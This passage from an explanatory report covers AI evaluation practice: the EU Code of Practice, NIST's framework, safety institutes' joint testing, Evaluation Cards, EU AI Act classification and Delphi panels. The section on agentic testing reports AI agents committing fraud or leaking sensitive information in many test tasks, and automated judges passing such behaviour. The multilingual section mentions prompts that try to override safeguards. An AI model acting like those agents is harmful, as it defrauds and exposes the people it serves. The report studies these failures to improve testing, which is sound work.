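The other exception is for a company that can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The December condition about missing expertise is gone, so a company with few experts of its own can still use the "similarly safe" exception.

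Outside evaluators also get some protection after a model's release. Companies must give an adequate number of them free access, except to similarly safe models. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally can't hold back evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

But the list of risks also limits what outsiders have to test. CDT had pointed out in March that assessors needed to examine only the risks the company had identified, and didn't have to look for omissions. The final rule on outside evaluation is also tied to identified risks. If the hiring tool's developer decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, the Code doesn't require it to bring in anyone to test for it.

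IAPP reported that industry groups generally found the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought its drafters had given in too much to technology companies. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

### The US AI Risk Management Framework

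In the United States, the government itself demanded a change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after consulting the public on earlier drafts. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the qualities by which the framework defines trustworthy AI, including safety, security, transparency, privacy, and fairness with harmful bias kept under control.

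The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The plan presented this as a way to keep government policy from interfering with free speech. In August 2026, NIST's website still offered the 2023 text, with a notice that a revised version was "in progress".

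The instruction's effect on assessments will depend on how NIST carries it out. Fairness is not among the subjects the White House told NIST to remove. An assessor could still compare a hiring tool's error rates for men and women under a framework that never mentions diversity, or measure a model's electricity use without referring to climate change. Misinformation is different because the word names the harm itself. If NIST deletes it without a replacement, organisations that rely on the framework may be less likely to look for false content. In the classroom test of impact assessment forms, students tended to notice the harms their form mentioned.

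A revision could also give companies an excuse to drop tests they already dislike. But their reporting on bias and environmental impact was falling before the Action Plan appeared, so the plan can't have started that decline.

### From safety institutes to measurement science

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It says it has refocused on the science behind evaluations because people need shared ways to understand AI systems in order to trust and adopt them.

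In July 2026, the network published a best practice guide for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that software can score without a person judging each answer, often by using another language model as the judge. Most of these measure what a model can do. The guide leaves out:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards, including red-teaming
- tests of AI agents
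- judgements by specialists of whether a model can do professional work
- a model's propensities, or tendencies
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, which the network calls an emerging field
- how to build a new test, and how to interpret the results.

The network's reasons are practical. Automated tests are cheap to repeat on a large scale and can be applied to every model in the same way, and new evaluators will probably start with them. The network recommends combining these tests with other methods, and its guide refers readers to other organisations' advice on agents and uplift studies. The network may cover the missing subjects in later publications.

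These are sensible reasons for a first guide. The network doesn't connect its new name or the guide's scope to a political dispute. Both changes fit governments' growing interest in adoption, but the case for political influence is much weaker here than for the US framework, where the White House gave an explicit instruction.

The guide gives specific advice within its scope. For example, evaluators often have to adjust their instructions to find out what a model can do, but the final score may be too high if they use the same questions for adjusting and scoring. The guide therefore suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets. With a 200-question benchmark, an evaluator might study three questions by hand, use 150 to adjust the instructions, and keep 47 for the final score.

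The guide also warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", so that evaluators end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they care about. An evaluation of the hiring tool could produce thousands of results on how often the tool agrees with recruiters and none on whether a rejected applicant could understand the tool's explanation well enough to appeal.

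The network recommends deciding deliberately whether to automate, and checking a sample of the automatic scores against human judgements. That check can reveal a bad scoring program, but not that the evaluator should have tested something else. Evaluators therefore have to decide what to measure first, and the guide tells them to define what they are measuring and why before they choose a benchmark.

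Some of those decisions also involve values. The guide gives the example of a hiring tool, which could be designed to miss as few strong candidates as possible or to let through as few unqualified ones as possible. The guide treats this choice as a matter of the business's objectives, although it also affects the strong candidates whom the tool rejects.

An evaluator who followed only this guide could not do everything the EU's Code requires. For a full assessment, the Code requires open-ended testing and lists red-teaming and uplift studies among the possible methods. It covers a model's propensities and effects as well as its capabilities. The Code gives automated tests as an example of the "lighter-touch" checks that companies run between full assessments. The EU belongs to the network, so European evaluators will need the further guides that the network says it may write.

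### The unpublished White House framework

Outsiders can read the EU's Code and the network's guide and criticise what they leave out, but they can't do the same with the framework the White House uses for voluntary testing of the most advanced AI models. Axios reported on 4 August 2026 that the government would not publish the updated version.

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) reported that companies take part by invitation and that some "trusted partners" get early access to the models. According to Londoño, the government will not reveal which companies it has invited, who the partners are, what criteria the evaluators use or how they reach their conclusions. Without the criteria or the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the update made the tests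 broader or narrower.

Londoño thinks evaluation is meant to build public trust, and objects mainly that secret tests can't do so. Independent researchers can't check whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound. People may suspect that a model passed because its developer has friends in the government, or that the government blocked one because of a political grudge. Londoño also asks whether a company that made a false claim about safety could still be liable for the damage after the government had approved its model.

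Londoño accepts one reason for secrecy, which is that details of the tests could help someone carry out a cyberattack with AI. But this is a critic's account of the government's motive, and the article quotes no official explaining the decision.

The security argument justifies hiding test questions, because publishing them could help an attacker or spoil the tests. It doesn't justify hiding the definition of which models the framework covers or the list of harms that evaluators look for, which would reveal much less. The EU has published both for its Code without publishing any test questions. Londoño similarly wants the government to restrict only the sensitive details.

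Londoño goes too far in calling a framework that raises more questions than it answers "worse than no framework at all". Evaluators working in secret might still find a dangerous flaw that the developer then repairs, which would benefit the public. But a favourable result gives outsiders little reason for confidence if they don't know what the evaluators tested. A model could pass because it resisted every attempt to misuse it for cyberattacks, even though nobody had examined how it treats job applicants. The White House published its September accord with the AI companies, but the companies' promise to hire outside auditors doesn't show what the government's own evaluators look for.

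## Do different evaluators reach the same result on the same model?

Two evaluators who run the same test on the same model often get different scores. Sometimes the cause is a bug or an unnoticed setting, and they can find it by comparing their work. In other cases the evaluators wanted to know different things, so both scores can be right.

### Three institutes test one model

In autumn 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a trial run for the new international network of institutes. They used public benchmarks they knew were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than Llama. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) gives the scores out of 100.

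| Institute | School maths (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD 2.0) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, no examples, step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and to the limit on how much the model could write. A model that reaches that limit before stating its answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning. After the correction, the largest gap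 was 1.6 points.

The reading test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents something. On this test, the teams deliberately tried different instructions. The US team spent extra time improving its wording, and the model scored 9.4 points higher than in the British team's test. Neither team made a mistake, but the choice of instructions partly determines what the test measures. The US score is a better estimate of what the model can do with skilled help, which matters when testing for dangerous capabilities because an attacker would also work on the wording. The British score is probably closer to what an employer would see if its staff typed quick questions.

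### Company scores on SWE-bench Verified

AI companies also used different methods to test the models they announced. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix problems in real software, and readers routinely compared companies' scores on it. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It averaged Claude Opus 4.5's score over 5 runs and Opus 4.6's over 25, this time with reasoning on, then went back to 5 runs for Opus 4.7. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI used 477 tasks and, when it gave details, averaged 4 runs. Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3.

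These choices affect a score in different ways. Suppose a model solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or 80.1%. On the full set of 500, it could score anywhere from 76.4%, if it failed the other 23 tasks, to 81.0%, if it solved them. Another model that scores 79% on the full set might therefore be better or worse. The number of runs matters less. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 cuts the random variation in the average score by more than half, but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. Extra tools or reasoning can raise the score.

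Companies could agree on the tasks and the number of runs and lose only convenience. Agreeing on tools would be harder, because a company may train its model to work with particular ones. Giving every model the same tools allows a comparison under equal conditions, while giving each model its own company's tools shows more of what customers will experience. An evaluator with enough money can run both versions and label them.

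OpenAI eventually concluded that this benchmark had serious faults and no longer meaningfully measured software skill. Evaluators could not have fixed these faults by agreeing on settings.

### A common record for evaluation results

Comparing methods by hand takes a long time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that automates part of the work.

The researchers first reviewed existing advice for evaluators. They selected 52 of 748 candidate publications and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists, although the paper's abstract says 10. Reporting and transparency accounted for 44% of the recommendations, while only 2% concerned instrumentation, which covers the software, logging and technical setup for running a test. The gap between the institutes' maths scores came from that kind of technical detail.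 Better reporting would have helped the teams find the cause sooner, but they still had to read each other's code.

Some of the recommendations conflict, and Reuel and colleagues do not try to resolve the conflicts. In their appendix, they discuss tensions between standard tests and tests designed for a particular purpose, and between thorough methods and affordable ones. Their checklist raises another trade-off, since keeping test questions secret prevents leaks but stops outsiders from repeating the test. Evaluators have to decide which problem is worse, and the answer may differ between a maths test and a test about biological weapons.

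The tool replaces the usual statement of a model, a benchmark and a score with a five-level record. The paper's example of the usual statement is that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH".

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
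| Split | Part of a benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full record shows that the figure covers only part of one MATH benchmark, so a reader won't mistake it for a score on the whole family. The composite level can be left empty for benchmarks that don't belong to a composite.

The tool then calculates four signals:

- *Reproducibility* shows whether the record includes the basic settings for repeating the test. These are the limit on the length of the output and the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's answers are. For AI agents, the tool also looks for the surrounding software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
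- *Completeness* is the share of 28 fields that contain information, such as the benchmark's purpose and known limitations.
- *Provenance* shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and lists risks associated with the benchmark.
- *Comparability* flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the scale. By this rule, the institutes' first maths scores would get a flag and their corrected ones would not.

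Researchers and policy readers see the same data in different forms. The research view lists each missing setting and shows which settings differed between two tests. The summary view, which opens first, describes a missing setting in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also shows what the benchmark measures, its main weakness and who it is for.

Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks, but they still worry that developers will present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that the documentation exists.

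### What the audit of 102,000 results found

By June 2026 the tool held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Each record is one combination of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic setting. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. In 180 cases a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

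These figures describe what is in the database. The database takes its results from evaluation software, public leaderboards and volunteers, so it may lack settings that a company published only in a long technical report. The evaluators may therefore have disclosed more than the audit found, though that doesn't help a reader who relies on the leaderboard.

The completeness figure needs more caution. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information in the 28 fields, but the tool gets much of that information from automatically generated descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median is low mostly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no description in the system, though their creators may have documented them well elsewhere.

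For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so a reader has no second result to compare it with. This finding depends less on missing details, though a second result could exist outside the database.

Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 181 groups are a tiny, non-random part of the database, so this rate does not mean that half of all results would change if someone repeated the test. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed such a difference on any metric.

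Some of the differences may come from the tool, which has to match different names for the same model or benchmark. In samples the researchers checked by hand, it identified models correctly 98.3% of the time but benchmarks only 77.4% of the time. In one large discrepancy, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the example doesn't specify which size each organisation tested.

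The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. It flags a 6.7-point difference on a 30-question test, which amounts to two answers and could easily be luck, but not a 4-point difference on a 10,000-question test, which is almost certainly real.

The audit therefore shows that large differences occur and that readers usually lack the information to explain them. It doesn't measure how many come from errors in setup and how many from different ideas of what to test. To find out, someone would have to examine the pairs one at a time, as the three institutes did.

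### When someone has to judge the answers

Evaluators have to judge whether a response is safe, whereas they can mark a maths answer right or wrong. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the international network's second joint exercise, which involved institutes and government offices from eight countries and the EU. Singapore's institute ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's safeguards. People at the participating institutes then judged the responses, and so did a third language model.

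Human and automated judges disagreed on 18.9% of the responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the response began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the model explained what the test required and recommended consulting a lawyer. The automated judge accepted the response as factual and noted the warning, but the human judge rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

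Better software might catch more of these cases, but first people would have to decide when a factual explanation amounts to help with wrongdoing. Vij and colleagues want clearer guidance on that question. Their human judges sometimes changed their verdicts when they reread a prompt.

Differences in law can also affect the result. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer worked as tests of malicious use in that setting. An evaluator in Hong Kong might have kept those prompts and reached a different score, even while agreeing on all the facts.

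In July 2025 the network tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of this exercise that tested whether two models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The network gave each model 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour. One judge's verdicts differed from the human verdicts in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%.

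Some of those verdicts were plain mistakes. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the automated judges classified the request as harmless. Other verdicts depended on the rule for what counts as failure. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human judges failed it for starting, while some automated judges passed it because it had not finished.

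Human judges also disagreed with each other about the same behaviour. They were unsure, for instance, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Some always chose pass or fail, while others were quicker to mark a case as not applicable. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the criteria for ambiguous tasks before the test. That would make the scores more consistent, but a rule about sending data to the doctor would still be based on a particular view of privacy.

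The exercise can't show how often two institutes would reach the same verdict, because each institute mostly judged its own languages. Only the English verdicts were systematically checked, by Australia, Japan and South Korea. The study of three psychiatrists had several experts rate every response and found low agreement among them.

South Korea's institute also tested the effect of temperature by running one of the models five times at each of eleven settings from 0 to 1. It found no significant difference in the model's safety scores. The audit counts leaving out the temperature and leaving out the output limit as equal omissions. This test covered only one model and one kind of task, but it suggests that leaving out the temperature may sometimes matter less than leaving out the output limit, which had distorted the maths scores in 2024.

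*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found no later exercise published by the network. All the public results therefore concern models from 2025 or earlier.

### Do assessors put a system in the same legal class?

Under the EU's AI Act, a system may be prohibited, high-risk, subject only to transparency duties, or largely free of special duties. Two assessors who classify the same system differently will therefore give a company very different advice.

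*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports a small test in which five experts assessed two open-source systems. A software tool had already proposed the high-risk class for both. All five experts agreed about the hiring system, which is unsurprising because the Act names recruitment software. They disagreed about the segmentation system. Three considered it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one couldn't tell.

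The segmentation tool's class depended on the Act's rule about biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their physical or behavioural characteristics. Two of the experts said the documentation alone didn't show that this rule applied. Of the 44 facts the software looks for, 38 remained unknown for one system and 39 for the other. Some of the disagreement might therefore disappear if the experts could question the developers. With only five experts and two systems, the study can't show how common such disagreements are.

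The same study shows a problem with measuring agreement. The experts also checked 15 facts that the software had proposed, and 62 of their 72 answers were "yes". Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.03, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. If 86% of all answers are "yes", two people answering at random at that rate will agree about 76% of the time, which leaves little room to exceed chance. The low alpha here doesn't mean that the experts often disagreed, so a reader needs the raw answers as well.

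Two assessors may also read the law differently. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements point to risks specific to AI, a question that takes more judgement.

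Companies often have to classify their systems without such experts. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) found that using the Act's scheme takes legal expertise, including knowledge of other EU product laws, and that non-experts struggle to interpret it. Automation doesn't remove the difficulty. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the two lower classes, so the choice between them can depend on keywords in a system's description. A company could therefore get a different classification by rewriting the description without changing the product.

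### Have the assessment tools been tested?

Assessors can agree perfectly while using a tool that does nothing to improve AI systems. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) looked for evidence of such improvement in 37 publications that discussed tests of 27 responsible AI tools, such as checklists, documentation forms and software for measuring fairness. Most of the tests examined *usability*, or how easily people can use a tool, usually through small qualitative studies in a laboratory. Few examined *effectiveness*, or whether using the tool causes the change its designers want.

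A form for documenting datasets can be usable without being effective. It is usable if engineers can understand the questions and complete it in a reasonable time. It is effective if, for example, fewer people misuse the data because of it. Engineers might like the form and complete it carefully, while their managers ignore what it reveals. A short laboratory test would miss this because it wouldn't include the managers.

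Berman and colleagues don't dismiss usability tests, since a form that people can't complete helps nobody. They also recognise that effectiveness is hard to measure when experts disagree about what fairness means and good measures of the outcome may not exist. But they point out that education researchers face similar problems and still test new teaching methods. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse to judge the quality of those studies, so that schools can see which methods have good evidence.

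Two of the tools from 2026 have had some testing. The five experts who classified the hiring tool also rated 37 legal requirements that the software had adapted to the two systems. For each criterion, such as correctness, at least 95% of their scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. The scores are encouraging about the quality of the output, but they don't show whether developers who receive the requirements build safer systems.

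Interviewees who tried the Evaluation Cards interface gave mostly favourable comments, and one policy specialist called the time it saved "huge". The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own networks, and they plan a more systematic usability study. To test whether the card works, they could give it to half of a group of buyers, give the other half an ordinary leaderboard, and ask everyone to choose a model. If it works, buyers with the card should be less likely to choose a model because of a score from an easier version of the test.

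## How can designers build an assessment tool while experts still disagree?

An employer that has to choose a hiring tool this year can't wait for experts to agree on what fairness means. Oliveira and Dalkir wrote for organisations in this position. They treat the design of an assessment tool as a negotiation over *knowledge claims*, statements about what matters in an AI system and why. Members of the design team propose and debate claims, then accept some, reject others and set a few aside until they can agree. Each accepted claim becomes a criterion, a short sentence in the finished tool.

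People who use the tool normally see only the criteria, so they can't tell which ones come from a law, which from a study that later research contradicted, and which from one manager's strong opinion. Oliveira and Dalkir therefore suggest filling in a *proposition sheet* for every claim.

### One sheet for each claim

The sheet has ten fields. The last column of the table follows an invented claim about the hiring tool.

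| Field | What the team writes there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The claim itself | A hiring tool should not mark people down for a gap in employment |
| Motivation | Why someone raised it | A rejected applicant who had been ill for two years complained |
| Academic or legal references | Outside sources that support it | A lawyer's advice that such a penalty could be disability discrimination |
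| Mentions | Where people have discussed it | The team's meeting in March |
| Previous use | Other assessment tools that include it | The firm's checklist for human recruiters |
| Criterion | The sentence that goes into the tool | "Adding a two-year gap lowers an application's score by no more than 2 points out of 100" |
| Application | Practical details | Score 200 old applications with and without a gap |
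| Proposed by | The employee who argues for the claim | The disability officer |
| Seconded by | A colleague who supports it | A data analyst |
| Decision | Retained, rejected or undecided | Undecided in March, retained in June |

At the March meeting, the head of engineering objects that a gap can matter, because a programmer who has been away for two years may not know the current software. Part of that objection is factual, so the analyst looks up everyone the firm hired in the past five years. Managers rated recruits with gaps about as highly as the others, except in a few technical jobs. The comparison is imperfect because it includes only the people with gaps whom recruiters hired anyway. Still, the team finds it convincing enough to keep the principle and add an exception for jobs where the manager has said in advance that recent practice is essential.

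They still disagree about the limit. The disability officer wants no penalty, and the head of engineering would accept 5 points. The personnel director sets the limit at 2, and in June the team marks the claim as retained.

A year later, the vendor releases a version that reads applicants' explanations for their gaps. Most of the original team has left. The new members see from the sheet that the lawyer's advice still applies but that the test used gaps without explanations. They keep the criterion and change the application field, so that the firm also tests gaps that applicants attribute to illness. They don't need to revisit the rest of the tool. The main benefit Oliveira and Dalkir expect is that when knowledge changes, a team can quickly find the criteria that depend on it, even if other people wrote them.

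The sheet has some obvious gaps. It has a field for a claim's supporters but none for its opponents, so the head of engineering's objection would have to go under "mentions". It also has no field for who chose the limit of 2 points. Oliveira and Dalkir want the supporters' names partly because those people's expertise adds authority to the claim, but a junior employee may hesitate to challenge a claim with a director's name on it. The paper also reports no trial of the sheet. In a simple trial, two groups could update the same tool after a change in the law, with only one group using the sheets, and researchers could compare how long each group took and what it missed.

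Designers do revise assessment tools. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a 2019 tool for judging models that predict patients' health. The designers revised the original 20 questions after comments from users, studies of how far assessors agreed, and changes in how researchers build such models. The new version has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation.

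### Defining the concept before the measure

The invented sheet jumps from a broad principle to a test with a number in it. Wallach and colleagues think AI evaluators make this jump too often. Their framework, which comes from the social sciences, separates four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term.
- The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, including the observable signs that count as evidence.
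- The *measurement instruments* are the tests, instructions to raters and scoring rules.
- The *measurements* are the results.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use existing research to list patterns of language that demean those groups, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. The measurement is the number of times these patterns occur in a system's output. The evaluators decide who should do the counting only after they have settled what to count. Linguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to receive such language, and paid online workers are cheaper but may need more training.

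This order separates arguments about the concept from arguments about the instrument, which people often have at the same time. Disabled people don't need to read any code to debate whether calling them "inspirational" is demeaning, and a programmer can check whether the program has left one of the patterns out of the total.

If evaluators don't define what they are measuring, raters have to supply their own definitions. Wallach and colleagues describe two well-known benchmarks for stereotypes whose raters had only a general definition. Those raters might disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Their disagreement could look like carelessness when it came from the lack of a precise definition. The team with the hiring tool could have the same trouble with "gap". One member may be thinking of illness and another of prison, and they may disagree less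 once they have listed the kinds of gap they mean.

Evaluators then check the definition and the instrument. They can ask whether the measure looks reasonable, covers the main aspects of the concept, and agrees with other trusted measures of the same thing. It should also differ from measures of other things, so a count of demeaning text shouldn't simply rise and fall with the amount of hostile text. Evaluators can also consider the consequences of using the measure. If a company uses the count to suppress demeaning text, it may also suppress answers to disabled people who want help writing about their own lives.

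Wallach and colleagues support their position with examples but don't compare teams that use the framework with teams that don't. One complaint is that evaluators lack the time or money to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues reply that the framework works without such consultation, though it is wise when the stakes are high. They also concede that nobody has a definitive answer to how much validity is enough.

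The framework also lets evaluators use two definitions when both are good. If they can't agree whether "inspirational" is demeaning, they can report a count under each definition, for example 40 demeaning passages per 1,000 answers under the narrow one and 65 under the broad one. Readers can then see how much the disagreement changes the count.

### Seeking consensus in rounds

In the *Delphi method*, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers show everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Reading the reasons can resolve disagreements that arose only because someone misunderstood a question.

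A designer can use the method to choose what goes into a tool. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a panel that used it to choose measures of privacy in artificially generated data. The organisers reviewed existing measures and turned their conclusions into statements for the experts to score. The panel needed three rounds of scoring, and every member took part in all of them.

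Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method on a larger scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk, including how vulnerable various groups were to each and who was responsible for dealing with it. They rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5, and the researchers declared a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

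Suppose 50 experts rate how vulnerable the public is to a risk. If 33 of them answer 5, 13 answer 4 and 4 answer 3, the median is 5. Of the 50 experts, 66% chose the median and 92% were within a point of it, which counts as a consensus. If three of those who answered 5 had answered 4, only 60% would have chosen the median and there would be no consensus, although opinion had hardly changed. A designer should therefore publish the distribution of answers as well as whether there was a consensus.

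The experts agreed much more often about extreme cases than about moderate ones. They reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk whose median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". This limits the method's usefulness for an assessment tool, because the hardest decisions usually concern systems that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous.

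Saeri and colleagues think the remaining disagreement about vulnerability is mostly factual, so better evidence could reduce it, but that the disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. For example, whether a company that supplies computing power is responsible for what its customers' AI systems do together depends partly on how much one blames distant causes. More rounds of the same survey won't answer that question. In their words, the method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

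A variant of the Delphi method called the *Policy Delphi* aims to map disagreement instead of reducing it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used it in *Governing rapid technological change* to study European AI policy with 29 experts. For some proposals, such as new citizen panels, they asked separately how likely and how desirable each one was. An expert could therefore favour citizen panels while expecting the EU not to create any, and the answers showed this pattern for public participation in general. Designers of an assessment tool could separate their questions in the same way. They might ask how often a hiring tool will reject qualified people with a career gap, and then what rate would be acceptable.

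The study was small, with 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, only three of them from industry. Seven people in the second round were new, and the organisers didn't show the panel the full results of the first, so the study is better evidence of the range of opinion than of whether discussion changes anyone's mind.

Any Delphi result also depends on who takes part. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and 79% of their panel came from Europe or North America. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that a numerical definition of consensus can suppress dissent or misrepresent people who agree only in part. An expert who would accept a criterion for large employers but not small ones may choose a 3. The process can also be slow. *FUTURE-AI* (2025), a guideline for healthcare AI, took 117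 experts two years.

### Keeping raters and measures apart

If three raters give one response 1, 3 and 5 and another response 3, 3 and 3, both responses have a mean and median of 3. But if 1 means "dangerous" and 5 means "excellent", the two responses call for different decisions. Someone should find out what the rater who gave the 1 saw before anyone uses the first response. All three raters consider the second one mediocre, so it may only need rewriting.

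A majority vote can hide just as much disagreement. If two raters pass all of 100 responses and the third, the only one with experience of suicidal patients, fails 20, the majority vote still passes all 100.

To avoid this, raters should score each item alone and give a reason. The report should show every score or, if the panel is large, how many raters chose each score. When scores are far apart, someone should read the reasons. A rater who made a mistake can correct it. If the raters understood the question differently, the designer can rewrite it. If they are applying different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, the report should say so.

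The psychiatrist study did not test whether people make better decisions when they see the separate scores. They might just pick the rater they like. With only three raters, people also can't tell whether a lone dissenter's view is shared by half the profession or by almost nobody.

Averages can also hide disagreement about probability. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, which let people express their own uncertainty. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, assuming no new efforts to reduce AI risks. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in that average, and individual experts were much further apart. An average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that half the panel said zero and half said 20%, and those two panels would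 give a government very different advice. The researchers have published their data, so readers can check how the individual estimates were distributed.

Designers can keep different measures apart for the same reason. In this invented comparison, an employer has tested three hiring tools:

| Product | Qualified applicants passed | Impact ratio for women | Points lost for a career gap |
|---|---|---|---|
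| A | 84% | 0.82 | 6 |
| B | 78% | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 76% | 0.80 | 7 |

Product C is worse than both of the others on every measure, so the employer can reject it without deciding how much each measure matters. Choosing between A and B requires that judgment. A total score would hide that judgment in the weights, so a designer may do better to leave the total out, as the Evaluation Cards tool does.

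This approach works less well with 30 products and 20 measures. Few products will be worse than another product on every measure, and a busy buyer will probably add up the scores in some rough way. A designer can help by letting buyers set their own weights for the measures and showing whether different weights change the ranking.

### A framework for outside assessors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to put a complete assessment process together. They began with gaps in existing tools and derived five requirements. A good process should:

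- examine both how people built a system and what resulted
- cover every stage, from the first idea to monitoring, and everyone involved
- give assessors clear instructions
- produce concrete recommendations
- come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. She interviews them with questions suited to their responsibilities and collects data, code and documents. She then rates the process and outcome of each stage separately as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". For example, one process rating covers whether the team considered how staff do the job today and got their organisation's approval for any changes. The matching outcome rating covers whether the finished system fits into the work.

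Keeping these ratings separate addresses a common disagreement. An expert the researchers interviewed said people "fight over" whether assurance should examine the process or the outcome. With both ratings, a reader can see when a careful team has built a poor system or a careless team has built a good one by luck.

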